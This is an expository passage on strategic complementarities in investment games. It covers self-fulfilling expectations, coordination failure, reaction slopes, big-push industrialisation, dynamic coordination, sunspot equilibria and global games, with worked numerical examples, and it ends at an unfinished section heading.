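# Strategic complementarities and confidence in investment games: how expectations about others' investment become self-fulfilling

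## An investment that pays only if others invest too

Strategic complementarity means that the more others do something, the more each person gains from doing it too. Investment often works this way. A shop on a new high street does better if other shops open there, and a company that builds charging stations needs others to sell electric cars. Such a firm has to judge both the project and what other firms will do. If each firm expects the rest to hold back, each holds back, and the expectation comes true. Economists tell similar stories about bank runs, currency attacks and countries that stay poor. Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008), in *Investor Sentiments*, name all three as cases in which outcomes may differ widely although the underlying economic conditions are much alike.

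The same loop can run through a whole economy. In *Coordination Failures* (2001), the macroeconomist Peter Howitt describes one version, in which firms expect customers to be hard to find. They put less effort into hiring, so vacancies fall and unemployed people take longer to find work. Incomes drop, people buy less, and customers become hard to find, as the firms expected. If the firms had expected plenty of customers, the same chain could have led to high income and low unemployment.

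### The two-firm game

A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, illustrates this. Two firms each decide whether to invest in a project without seeing the other's decision. In each cell below, firm 1's payoff comes first.

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 invests** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
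| **Firm 1 does not invest** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

θ (theta) stands for the *fundamental*, meaning whatever determines the project's payoff apart from anyone's beliefs or choices, such as productivity or cost. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, credit the example to van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, and it has been a standard case since.

Izmalkov and Yildiz interpret the payoffs as those of a project that succeeds only if both firms invest. Each investor receives 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, and investing costs c either way. If both firms invest, each nets 1 − c, which is θ. A firm that invests alone nets −c, which is the θ − 1 in the table. If θ is 0.6, the cost is 0.4.

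On that reading, investing resembles buying a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if the other firm buys one too. The ticket is a good buy if the chance that the other firm buys is better than 0.4. To get the general rule, let p be the probability that one firm attaches to the other's investing. Its expected payoff from investing is

p × θ + (1 − p) × (θ − 1) = θ − (1 − p).

Staying out pays 0, so the firm does better to invest whenever p is above 1 − θ. With θ = 0.6 again, a firm that puts the other's chance of investing at 0.5 expects to make 0.1 and invests. At 0.3 it expects to lose 0.1 and stays out, and at 0.4 it is indifferent. The better the project, the less confident the firm needs to be that the other will invest. At θ = 0.9 it breaks even if that chance is 0.1, while at θ = 0.2 it does better to invest only if the chance is above 0.8.

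A firm's *best response* is its best choice given what the other firm does. An *equilibrium* (in full a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. When θ lies between 0 and 1, the game has two obvious equilibria, one in which both firms invest and one in which neither does. Suppose θ = 0.6. If both firms invest, each makes 0.6, and a firm that pulled out would make 0. If neither invests, each makes 0, and a firm that invested alone would lose 0.4. If only one firm invests, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the investor would do better by staying out and the other firm would do better by joining.

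Each equilibrium rests on a self-fulfilling expectation. Both firms invest if each expects the other to, and neither invests if each expects the other to stay out. The firms don't need to be certain. With θ at 0.6, two firms facing the same project both invest if each puts the other's chance of investing at 70 per cent, and both stay out if each puts it at 30 per cent. It is hard to blame either firm for the second outcome, since each made its best choice given its forecast and was right to think the other would probably stay out.

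There is also an equilibrium in which each firm invests with probability 1 − θ, here 0.4, which leaves the other firm indifferent between investing and not investing. This equilibrium is unstable because a firm that believed the other would invest with probability 0.41 would invest for certain.

When θ is below 0 or above 1, a firm's best choice does not depend on what it expects its partner to do. At θ = 1.2 it should invest, because it makes 0.2 even if it invests alone. At θ = −0.1 it should not, because it loses money even if its partner invests too. Some of the main arguments about which equilibrium people will play rely on these extreme cases.

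With θ between 0 and 1, the equilibrium without investment is a *coordination failure*, meaning an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than another equilibrium of the same game. At θ = 0.6 the two firms forgo 0.6 each. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, explain that such a state can last because nobody gains by changing first, even though everybody would gain if all changed together. According to Howitt, economists once used the term for markets where prices failed to adjust to match supply with demand, and the newer sense took over only in the 1980s. The newer sense is also narrower than the everyday one. A firm that invests alone at θ = 0.6 loses 0.4 and has failed to coordinate with its partner, but this outcome does not count as a coordination failure because it is not an equilibrium.

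Cooper and John distinguish strategic complementarity from *positive spillovers*, which often accompany it. A spillover is positive if more investment by others raises a firm's payoff, whether or not it changes how much the firm wants to invest. Complementarity means that more investment by others makes the firm want to invest more. If a factory builds a flood wall that also shelters its neighbour, the neighbour gets a positive spillover but has less reason to build its own wall, which is the opposite of complementarity. The two-firm game has both features, because a partner's investment raises an investing firm's payoff by 1 and turns investing from a losing choice into a winning one.

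Experimental economists also use "investment game" for what many of them call the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. In the version that EconPort (2006), a teaching site for laboratory economics, describes, two players start with $10 each. If the first hands over all $10, the second ends up with $40 and may return as much or as little as they like. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010) call the game a popular way to measure how far individuals trust others. Unlike in the two-firm game, the players move one after the other, and a second player who cares only about money keeps everything, whatever the first player expected. In the two-firm game, investing is the more profitable choice for each firm if the other invests.

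### Uncertainty about the project and about the other firm

A firm may not know θ, because costs or demand are hard to predict. Even if it knows θ exactly, it may not know whether the other firm will invest. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty *strategic uncertainty*. Angeletos and Lian (2016), in *Incomplete Information in Macroeconomics*, complain that applied work often confounds it with uncertainty about fundamentals. Laboratory experiments can separate the two, and Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, discusses experiments whose subjects were uncertain only about one another's choices.

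Two firms that both know a project is good may still have reason to worry, because that fact may not be *common knowledge* between them. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class whose students have each learned that the instructor will be late. This implies nothing about what any student thinks the others know.

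In the two-firm game, this gap can prevent a worthwhile investment. Suppose θ is 0.6 and both firms know it, but firm 1 thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that firm 2 has misread the figures and believes θ is below zero. A firm with that belief would never invest, so firm 1 puts the chance that firm 2 invests at 30 per cent at most. Firm 1 would invest only if that chance were above 40 per cent, so it stays out, even though both firms know the project is worth doing together.

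Firm 1 may still stay out after learning that firm 2 has read the figures correctly. Suppose it suspects, again with a probability of 70 per cent, that firm 2 thinks firm 1 has probably misread them. A firm with that worry stays out, for the reason just given, so firm 1 stays out too. Adding further layers of doubt gives the same result.

A *higher-order belief* is a belief about other people's beliefs. What firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about θ is a second-order belief, and what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes is a third-order one. Managers aren't assumed to work through these chains consciously. Angeletos and Lian build their theory on higher-order beliefs but call them "the machinery, not the essence" of what they are studying, which is each firm's forecast of what other firms will do.

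The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the first mathematical treatment of common knowledge to a 1967 report by Friedell, and the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis's *Convention* of 1969.

Equilibrium is an awkward tool for studying coordination failure, because in the equilibrium where neither firm invests, each knows exactly what the other will do. Howitt asks why people who can predict one another that precisely can't manage the seemingly easier task of agreeing on the better equilibrium. Angeletos and Lian see much the same oddity in the models of the 1980s, where people coordinate perfectly within each equilibrium and fail only by ending up in a worse one. Both objections seem right, and they explain why later work puts so much effort into describing firms that are unsure what the others will do.

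### Confidence in the project and confidence in others

The idea that investment depends on more than calculation is usually traced to two remarks in John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes wrote that most decisions with long consequences come from "animal spirits", which he described as "a spontaneous urge to action rather than inaction". In the same chapter, he compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who must pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average taste of all entrants, so each entrant tries to guess what the others will choose while the others do the same.

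The beauty contest is about guessing what other people in the stock market think, whereas animal spirits are a matter of temperament and don't require other people. Modern theorists use "animal spirits" in a sense closer to the beauty contest. Angeletos and Lian say an economy has animal spirits if its outcomes can differ while everyone's beliefs about the fundamentals stay the same.

The meaning of "confidence" has drifted in a similar way, and the word has at least three uses. It can mean optimism about a project (a high estimate of θ), optimism about what others will do, or the reading of a confidence index. Statisticians build these indexes from survey answers about the economic outlook, and they may pick up either sort of optimism or something else. (Keynes used "state of confidence" for how firmly investors hold a forecast, so a person could be quite confident of a slump.) For self-fulfilling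 investment, the relevant sense is optimism or pessimism about how much others will invest, beyond what fundamentals explain, since a firm that expects others to invest because θ is 0.95 is only reading the project correctly.

An observer who sees only that a firm invested cannot tell whether it was optimistic about the project or about others investing. The expected payoff from investing is θ + p − 1, so raising the firm's estimate of θ by 0.1 has the same effect as raising p by 0.1. A firm that puts θ at 0.6 and p at 0.3 expects to lose 0.1 and stays out. If it raises its estimate of θ to 0.8, or instead raises p to 0.5, it expects to make 0.1 and invests. The difficulty of telling these two cases apart affects nearly all the statistical evidence on the subject.

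Optimism about θ and optimism about the other firm have different consequences, though. Suppose θ is −0.1 but both firms believe it is 0.6. If both invest, each was right about the other, but each still loses 0.1 because their beliefs don't change θ. Now suppose θ is 0.6, both firms know it, and each expects the other to invest without any good reason to. Both invest and make 0.6, so their expectations turn out to be correct even though they were unfounded when formed.

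## How complementarities create several equilibria

In the two-firm game, each firm could only invest or stay out. Most firms also decide how much to invest, and then complementarity alone no longer guarantees several equilibria. Cooper and John worked out what else is needed, using a model abstract enough to cover many explanations of slumps.

### The reaction slope

Let V(a, e) be a firm's payoff when it chooses the action a and every other firm chooses e. The action can be spending on machines, output or effort. Subscripts 1 and 2 denote derivatives with respect to the firm's own action and the others' action. Positive spillovers mean V₂ > 0. Complementarity means V₁₂ > 0, so a higher e raises the firm's marginal payoff from a.

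A firm expands until the last unit adds nothing, so V₁ = 0. If the others then raise e slightly, complementarity makes a little more a worth having, and the firm expands again until diminishing returns (V₁₁ < 0) bring the gain from the last unit back to zero. Its best response rises by

ρ = −V₁₂ / V₁₁

for each unit by which the others raise theirs. This is the *reaction slope*, and it is positive exactly when there is complementarity.

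When all firms are alike, a common level e is an equilibrium if a firm's best response to e is e itself. Suppose the best response is 0.2 + 0.6e, so ρ is 0.6 everywhere. If firms expect 0.9, each chooses 0.74. If they then expect 0.74, each chooses 0.644, and repeating this process leads to 0.5. Expectations that start at 0.1 also converge to 0.5. This game has only one equilibrium despite its complementarity.

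Suppose that 0.3 and 0.8 were both equilibria. As the others moved from 0.3 to 0.8, a firm's best response would also have to rise from 0.3 to 0.8. Its average slope over that range would be 1, so ρ must be at least 1 somewhere in between. Such a slope does not guarantee a second equilibrium, because a firm's best response can climb steeply while staying above what the others do. But if the slope is above 1 at an equilibrium, there must be other equilibria. The two-firm game easily meets this condition, because a firm's best response jumps from staying out to investing as soon as the other's chance of investing passes 1 − θ.

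A reaction slope below 1 still magnifies shocks. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and good news would lead each firm to invest one unit more if the others' investment did not change. Each firm then adds 0.6 units in response to the others' extra unit, 0.36 in response to that increase, and so on, so each invests 1/(1 − ρ), or 2.5, units more in total. The multiplier is the same if the news reaches only one firm. With two firms, the one that hears it invests about 1.56 units more and the other about 0.94, for a total of 2.5. At ρ = 0.9 the multiplier is 10. Large swings in investment therefore do not prove that an economy has several equilibria.

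If spillovers are positive throughout, everyone prefers equilibria with more investment. As all firms move up from the lower equilibrium, the others' extra investment raises a firm's payoff, while small changes in its own investment have no first-order effect because it is always choosing the best level. Negative spillovers reverse the ranking. For example, firms that advertise only to take customers from one another may each advertise more when rivals do, but all would prefer the equilibrium with the least advertising. Complementarity is therefore needed for several equilibria, and spillovers determine which one people prefer. Cooper and John add that with positive spillovers, even the best equilibrium usually has too little investment, because no firm takes into account how its investment benefits the others.

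### A worked example

Suppose a firm that invests a when the others invest e gets the payoff a × g(e) − a²/2, where g(e) = 3e² − 2e³ and all investments lie between 0 and 1. The firm earns g(e) on each unit it invests, and its investment costs a²/2. The rate g(e) is S-shaped, rising from 0.028 when the others invest 0.1 to 0.5 when they invest 0.5 and 0.972 when they invest 0.9. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, uses the same form with any S-shaped g.

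The gain from the last unit is g(e) − a, so the best response is g(e). Its slope is ρ = 6e(1 − e), which is 0 at either end, 1.5 in the middle and above 1 between roughly 0.21 and 0.79. An equilibrium needs

e = 3e² − 2e³.

One solution is e = 0. Dividing by e leaves 2e² − 3e + 1 = 0, or (2e − 1)(e − 1) = 0, so the other solutions are 1/2 and 1. The payoff at an equilibrium is e²/2, which gives 0, 1/8 and 1/2 at e = 0, 1/2 and 1.

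What happens to firms that expect something slightly different from 1/2? In the table, each row shows the best response to the row above.

| Round | Starting from 0.45 | Starting from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

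Each round can be a year in which firms react to the previous year's investment, or a step in one firm's reasoning about what the others will do once they have thought about it too. In either case, a difference of 0.1 in the initial expectation determines whether the outcome is the worst or the best, although the project is the same in both columns.

Part of this pattern holds in a broad class of games with complementarity. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, survey results showing that these games always have a smallest and a largest equilibrium, and that repeated best responses lead up to the smallest from the lowest possible actions and down to the largest from the highest. If players rule out every strategy that could never be worth choosing, and know that the others do the same, they can rule out everything outside the range between these two equilibria.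 In the example, that range runs from 0 to 1, so this reasoning rules out nothing.

In this example, firms must jointly raise investment above 0.5 for it to keep rising after they stop coordinating. If all firms moved together from 0 to 0.1, each would lose about 0.002. A joint move to 0.4 would earn each firm about 0.061, but the best response to 0.4 is 0.352, so investment would fall back to 0 once coordination stopped.

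The good equilibrium can also vanish. Suppose the fundamental θ multiplies the return, so that the payoff is θ × a × g(e) − a²/2. The example above has θ = 1. At θ = 0.9, the highest equilibrium is 0.83, a sixth lower than in that example. Below θ = 8/9, about 0.889, zero is the only equilibrium, so optimism cannot sustain investment. A 12 per cent fall in the fundamental from θ = 1 is therefore enough to eliminate investment entirely.

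### Where the complementarity comes from

Cooper and John call demand perhaps the most compelling source of complementarity. People who earn their income in one industry spend most of it on the products of others, so when one industry expands, the rest can sell more. This would not affect a firm's plans in a perfectly competitive market, where it could sell any amount at the going price. It matters to a firm with some power over its price, which must consider how many customers it will have. In one of Cooper and John's examples, the people in each of two industries spend half their income on the other's product. The reaction slope is 1/2, the multiplier is 2, and there is a single equilibrium apart from a degenerate case with no production.

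To get several equilibria from demand, economists usually add increasing returns, meaning that unit costs fall as output grows. *Multiple expectational equilibria under monopolistic competition* (Kiyotaki, 1988) shows that an economy of firms with power over their prices can then have one equilibrium in which entrepreneurs expect strong future demand and invest, and another in which they expect weak demand and hold back. Both expectations are rational because each comes true, but everyone is better off in the optimistic equilibrium. Kiyotaki found that an investment subsidy offsets the tendency of such firms to invest too little even when they are optimistic, and can also change their expectations from pessimistic to optimistic. In the worked example, a subsidy that took investment past 0.5 would make firms optimistic, and they would keep investing after it ended.

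The best-known version of the demand story concerns poor countries. In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that many industries might be able to modernise profitably together even though none could do so alone, an idea that became known as the "big push". Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) modelled this idea in *Industrialization and the Big Push* and found that the argument needs more assumptions than Rosenstein-Rodan's followers had supposed.

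In their model, people spend equal amounts on the products of many sectors. Small workshops in every sector make one unit per worker, and one firm per sector can build a factory. Suppose there are 100 workers per sector, and a factory needs 55 of them to set up, after which every further worker makes two units. The wage is 1, and so is the price, because the workshops would undercut anything higher. If one firm builds a factory, it sells 100 units, needs 50 workers to make them and 55 to set up, and loses 5. Its owners then have less to spend. If every sector builds a factory, income per sector falls to 90 and each firm loses 10. When firms help one another only by earning and spending profits, an investment that loses money when one firm makes it also loses money when all of them do, so there is a single equilibrium.

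The result changes if factories have to pay more than workshops to compensate people for disagreeable work. Suppose the factory wage is 1.2 and setting up a factory takes 36 workers. A lone factory again sells 100 units, employs 86 people, pays them 103.2 and loses 3.2. But its workers earn 17.2 more, so total spending rises even though the investor loses. If all sectors invest, each employs all 100 of its workers, 36 to set up and 64 to produce 128 units. Wages come to 120 and each firm makes a profit of 8. Staying in workshops and industrialising are now both equilibria, and people prefer the second, because the higher wage exactly compensates workers for the disagreeable work and the profits are extra income.

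Murphy and colleagues describe two other routes to the same result. The first is timing. A firm that builds now and sells later moves income into the future, when other investors will need customers, so it can help them even if it loses money itself. They link this to the historian John Sawyer's account of nineteenth-century American entrepreneurs, whose excessive optimism was so widespread that it helped create the growth they had counted on. The model produces the same outcome with entirely rational investors. In a variant of the model, however, the equilibrium with more investment can be the worse one, because firms take workers away from production in the period when their work adds most to income. The second route is shared infrastructure. A railway has large fixed costs and needs many customers, while factories need the railway to reach their own customers, so its builders may hold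 back for fear that the factories won't be built.

The demand argument is weaker if trade is free and cheap, as Murphy and colleagues point out, because a factory can then sell to the whole world and does not depend on its neighbours' wages. In reply, they cite figures from Chenery and co-authors, who studied fast-growing economies between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. In countries of more than 20 million people, domestic demand accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of the growth in industrial output. This makes it plausible that the size of home markets limited industry in that period, though it doesn't show that any country was stuck in the worse of two equilibria. The railway argument does not depend on closed borders.

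Complementarity can also arise in shared production. In a 1983 model by John Bryant, which Cooper and John restate, output depends on the smallest contribution anyone makes, so effort beyond what the others supply is wasted. If each person's payoff is the smallest effort in the group minus half the square of their own effort, then any common effort level from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by doing more or less than the rest. Over this range, each person's payoff rises from 0 to 1/2 and the reaction slope is always 1.

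Peter Diamond's 1982 search model contains another source of complementarity. People who produce something must find a trading partner before they can consume, and partners are easier to find when many people produce. In Cooper and John's simplified version, each person gets one chance to produce, at a cost that varies from person to person, and accepts if the cost is below a cutoff. When others use a higher cutoff, the chance of finding a partner rises, so each person's best cutoff rises too. If costs lie between 0 and the value of the good, nobody producing and everybody producing are both equilibria. A bell-shaped distribution of costs adds a third equilibrium between them. If the good is worth 1 and the share of people with costs below e is 3e² − 2e³, the best cutoff follows the same curve g(e) as in the worked example.

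### How narrow the conditions are

A common objection is that these models need special parameter values. *Discussion of "Coordinating Business Cycles"* (Chamley, 2015) illustrates this clearly with a simple version of the demand story. The total amount of labour is fixed, and each firm makes its own variety of product. A firm can pay a fixed cost to lower its unit cost from 1 to α. Its price falls in proportion, and its profit is a fixed fraction of its sales. The outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution* σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between products. At σ = 1.5, a product that becomes 1 per cent cheaper than the rest gains about 1.5 per cent in quantity relative to them.

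When the other firms invest, the economy produces more with the same labour, so real income rises by a factor of 1/α. But their products also become cheaper, so a non-investing firm's share of spending is multiplied by α^(σ−1). Its profit therefore changes by a factor of α^(σ−2), which is above 1 only if σ is below 2. If σ is above 2, the other firms' investment reduces the firm's sales and its incentive to invest.

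With α = 0.8 and σ = 1.5, profits before paying for the investment are as follows, if profit when nobody invests is 100.

| | Others do not invest | Others invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm does not invest** | 100 | 111.8 |
| **Firm invests** | 111.8 | 125 |

Investing adds 11.8 per cent of baseline profit if the other firms stay out and 13.2 per cent if they invest. It is an equilibrium both for all firms to invest and for none to invest only if the investment costs between 11.8 and 13.2 per cent of baseline profit. If it costs less, every firm invests whatever it expects the others to do, and if it costs more, none does.

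That range is narrow, but payoffs within it can differ considerably. At a cost of 12.5, every firm makes 112.5 if all invest and 100 if none does. The table also shows that at a cost of 20, all firms would be better off investing together, with 105 each, but a firm that expected the others to invest would make 111.8 by staying out. At costs from 13.2 up to 25, the firms forgo a joint gain because each would rather let the others pay. A subsidy could help here, but greater confidence could not.

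A larger cost reduction widens the window. If investing halves unit cost, the window runs from 41 to 59 per cent of baseline profit. The limit on σ is harder to accept, because firms in models of this kind charge σ/(σ − 1) times their marginal cost. An elasticity below 2 therefore means prices more than twice marginal cost, and an elasticity of 1.5 means prices three times as high as marginal cost.

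Chamley himself notes that the limit rises above 2 once labour and capital can adjust. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025), in *Coordinating business cycles*, the paper whose earlier version Chamley was discussing, derive the general condition. Write s for capital's share in production and ν for how steeply wages must rise to draw out more work. Several equilibria then require

σ − 1 < (1 + ν) / (s + ν).

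If labour hardly responds to wages, ν is very large, the right-hand side approaches 1, and σ must be below 2, as in Chamley's version. With a capital share of a third, the limit on σ is 2.8 at ν = 0.5 and approaches 4 as ν approaches zero. The limit depends on ν because firms that expand together also compete for workers and machines. If wages rise sharply, one firm's expansion discourages others from expanding, and this can outweigh the gain in demand. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel show that decreasing returns relax the condition a little further. But even when the condition holds, several equilibria exist only while productivity and the capital stock are in a middle range. A limit of 2.8 still implies prices at least 56 per cent above marginal cost, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

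In the big push model, too, both equilibria exist only for a narrow range of set-up costs. With the 20 per cent wage premium used above, a factory must take between 33.3 and 40 workers to set up, and without a premium the range disappears. The timing version has a wider range if households do not mind when they spend their income. With the same 100 workers and two units per worker, and with next period's spending valued at 0.9 of today's, both equilibria exist for any set-up cost between 45 and 90 workers. But when everyone invests, people have little to spend now and much to spend later, so they want to borrow, and the interest rate rises until they no longer do. If households' spending plans respond to interest rates with an elasticity of 2, the range shrinks to between 45 and about 46.5 workers, and at an elasticity of 1 it disappears.

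The best answer to the objection is that these channels can operate together, and several equilibria depend on the total reaction slope. If demand and a shared railway would each give a slope of 0.6 and their effects add up, the combined slope is 1.2, and only competition for workers and funds lowers it. Even a total slope below 1, such as 0.9, gives a multiplier of 10, so an economy with one equilibrium can still be very sensitive to news or mood. The objection is a good reason to doubt any particular story about two equilibria, but a much weaker argument against complementarity itself.

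### Firms that can wait and watch

In all of these models, firms decide simultaneously. If they can move in sequence, the coordination problem seems to disappear. In the two-firm game with θ = 0.6, suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's choice before making its own. If firm 1 has invested, firm 2 makes 0.6 by investing and nothing by staying out, so it invests. Firm 1 anticipates this and invests. Bryant had already pointed out that sequencing decisions may solve coordination problems. Murphy and colleagues mention a similar argument by Farrell and Saloner, but answer only that they believe simultaneous choice captures the essential features of industrialisation.

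In Gale's (1995) *Dynamic coordination games*, each of N firms can invest once, at any date, and sees which firms have already invested. A firm that invests pays a fixed cost and then earns income every period, which grows with the share of firms that have invested. All firms would be best off if they all invested immediately. But an early investor may lose money until enough others follow, so each firm has a reason to wait for others to invest first.

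Gale's first result supports the objectors. For a given number of firms, delay disappears as the time they need to react to one another approaches zero. Once enough firms have invested that investing is profitable whatever the others do, the rest invest at once. A firm whose investment would bring the total to that number knows this and does not wait long, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first. But if the reaction time is fixed, there are also equilibria in which the wait grows in proportion to the number of firms, and with enough firms there is one in which nobody ever invests. In the equilibria with a long wait, a firm that invests early does not make the others invest sooner, so it gains nothing by doing so. In the equilibrium without investment, a firm that invested would get the others to follow, but too late for it to recover its cost.

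An example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose income is proportional to the share of firms that have invested, and is worth twice the cost of investing once all firms have invested. There are 150 firms, and a delay of one period reduces the value of income by 1 per cent. In the equilibrium without investment, a firm that went first would wait 75 periods for the others to follow and recover only about 95 per cent of its cost, so no firm goes first. If firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year, a period lasts ten or eleven weeks and the wait would be about 15 years. If the same firms could respond to one another within a day, the wait would be 75 days and a firm that went first would nearly double its money, so the outcome without investment would no longer be an equilibrium.

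The timing of the benefits also matters. If an investor must pay one period before its income starts, the only equilibrium is for all firms to invest immediately, because a firm that starts together with the others loses nothing by paying early. Gale found it odd that removing the first period's income speeds up investment. It does so because firms compare investing now with investing a little later, and the change removes the advantage of being late.

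Most versions of the game also have equilibria with quick investment, so the results on delay show that it can happen, not that it will. Gale's last theorem comes closer to showing that it will. It assumes that each firm sees only how many others have invested, that decisions to invest sometimes fail to take effect, and that the benefits of others' investment arrive a period late. Under these assumptions, if there are enough firms, none starts investing in a large class of equilibria. Quick investment had relied on each early firm believing that its own move would trigger the rest, and that belief is hard to sustain with many firms and a little noise.

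For actual investment, much depends on how fast firms can observe and copy one another. Firms can announce a project in a day, but Gale notes that an announcement may be a bluff, and that competitors may want to see construction before they believe it. Construction time then lengthens the reaction time, which makes delay easier to sustain. A handful of large companies that watch one another closely should find it much easier to start investing than thousands of small ones. Someone with influence over many firms can reduce the number of independent decisions. Hellmann (1996) and a co-author model a large bank that does this, building on the approach of Murphy and colleagues. A bank with enough market power can set off the whole push by coordinating the investments of only some of the firms.

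## What decides which equilibrium is played

Few economies have a bank powerful enough to set off investment everywhere. Without one, the two-firm game at θ = 0.6 has an equilibrium with investment and one without, and the payoffs don't determine which is played. Some economists assume that an outside event determines it. Others found that if firms observe θ with slight errors, only one outcome remains.

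### Sunspots

Karl Shell and David Cass call any publicly observed event a *sunspot* if it does not itself affect payoffs but people use it to coordinate. They borrowed the word as a joke from William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who tried to explain the business cycle by the spots on the sun.

Suppose θ is 0.6 and both firms watch the same weather forecast. If the forecast is sunny, each expects the other to invest, and invests. If it is rainy, each stays out. Neither firm gains by deviating, because both outcomes are equilibria. If the forecast is sunny half the time, each firm makes 0.3 on average, and investment fluctuates even though the project stays the same.

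Shell (2007) remarks in *Sunspot Equilibrium* that game theorists were not shocked by random outcomes in a world without random fundamentals. Macroeconomists took longer to accept them because they wanted to see such outcomes in a complete model of markets with rational participants. Costas Azariadis supplied one in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (1981), and Cass and Shell supplied a simpler one in *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983). Their economy has two goods, two generations and no production, and sunspots affect neither what people own nor what they like. If everyone could trade in advance and agreed on the odds, sunspots would change nothing, because people who dislike risk would insure one another against the risk sunspots create. But if the younger generation is born after the sunspot appears, it cannot buy that insurance, and who consumes what can depend on the sunspot.

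Woodford's *Self-Fulfilling Expectations and Fluctuations in Aggregate Demand* (1990) applied the idea to investment. When firms revise their expectations of future demand, they change how much they invest now. A multiplier enlarges the effect on current demand, and the resulting fluctuations can be entirely self-fulfilling.

The usual objection is that all this assumes people agree on what the event means. Cass and Shell's consumers share the same beliefs about the odds of a sunspot, and the older ones correctly foresee the prices that will follow in either case. Woodford (1987), in *Three Questions about Sunspot Equilibria as an Explanation of Economic Fluctuations*, argued that responding to a sunspot becomes rational only once a large part of the population already responds to it in the same way. In the example, suppose the forecast is sunny but firm 1 sees only a 30 per cent chance that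 firm 2 treats sun as a cue to invest. Firm 1 needs 40 per cent, so it stays out, and the firms still have a coordination problem, now over whether to treat the forecast as a cue.

Woodford's partial answer is that people could learn the cue. He supposed that they record the inflation that followed each state of the sunspot variable and use that record to forecast. In Azariadis's model, this kind of learning can lead people away from the equilibrium without sunspots and towards one with them, so nobody has to start with exactly the right beliefs. But a large enough share of people must watch the same variable, and there are countless candidates. Woodford thought the most likely one was a very small shock to fundamentals. People have to respond to such a shock a little anyway, which explains why they all watch it, and they may end up responding far too much. This seems to me the most believable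 form of the theory, though a shock to fundamentals is not strictly a sunspot.

Sunspot models make some predictions. In one of Woodford's, investment can cycle by itself because workers cannot borrow against future wages while banks lend freely to entrepreneurs, and either easier consumer credit or a limit on bank loans stops the cycles. But the theory does not link θ to the outcome when both equilibria exist. The weather can coordinate two firms just as well at θ = 0.05 as at θ = 0.95, although a firm that invests alone loses 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

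### A small private error

Carlsson and van Damme supplied that link in 1993 with the *global game*, a coordination game in which each player sees the fundamental with a small private error. In Morris and Shin's version, each of the two firms sees a signal x, which is θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before the signals arrive, the firms regard every value of θ as equally likely, so a firm's best estimate of θ is its signal x. If p is again the chance that the other firm invests, a firm with signal x expects to make x − (1 − p) by investing.

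Take σ = 0.1, and start with what a firm would do whatever it expected of the other.

1. A firm with a signal below 0 expects to lose money even if the other is certain to invest. It stays out.
2. Now consider a firm with a signal of 0.1. The two signals differ by an amount with a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 0.14, so this firm sees a 24 per cent chance that the other's signal is below 0. The other firm therefore invests with a probability of at most 76 per cent. At an estimate of 0.1 the firm needs 90 per cent, so it stays out too. The same calculation rules out investment at every signal below 0.148.
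3. Each firm can work this out about the other. A firm with a signal of 0.2 sees a 36 per cent chance that the other's signal is below 0.148, which leaves at most a 64 per cent chance that the other invests. It needs 80 per cent and stays out. This rules out investment up to 0.245, and the reasoning starts again from there.

The same argument works downwards from high signals. A firm with a signal above 1 invests whatever it expects the other firm to do. A firm with a signal of 0.9 needs only a 10 per cent chance that the other invests, and there is a 24 per cent chance that the other's signal is above 1, so it invests too.

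| Steps after the first | Firms stay out below | Firms invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.522 |

The lower bound cannot stop below 1/2. Suppose it stopped at some k below 1/2. A firm whose signal is exactly k thinks the other firm's signal is as likely to be below k as above it, and the other firm stays out if its signal is below k. The other firm therefore invests with probability at most 1/2, so the first firm's expected payoff from investing is at most k − 1/2, which is negative. It stays out, and so do firms with signals slightly above k, so the bound rises above k. The upper bound falls to 1/2 by the same argument in reverse. Each firm therefore invests exactly when its signal exceeds 1/2, which is a *threshold strategy*.

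The size of the error affects only the number of steps. With σ = 0.01, the first step raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.027, but the chain still ends at 1/2. The chain fails to start only at σ = 0. A firm that sees θ = 0.1 then knows that the other firm also sees 0.1, and both equilibria exist again.

Surprisingly, at σ = 0.01, a firm with a signal of 0.45 stays out even though it is almost certain that θ is nowhere near 0 and that the other firm knows this too. It stays out because the other firm may have a slightly lower signal, and a firm with that signal would worry about one lower still, and so on down to signals below 0, at which no firm would invest. Morris and Shin mention a comparison with Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, where a small doubt about the other side can also build on itself.

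### Why the cutoff is one half

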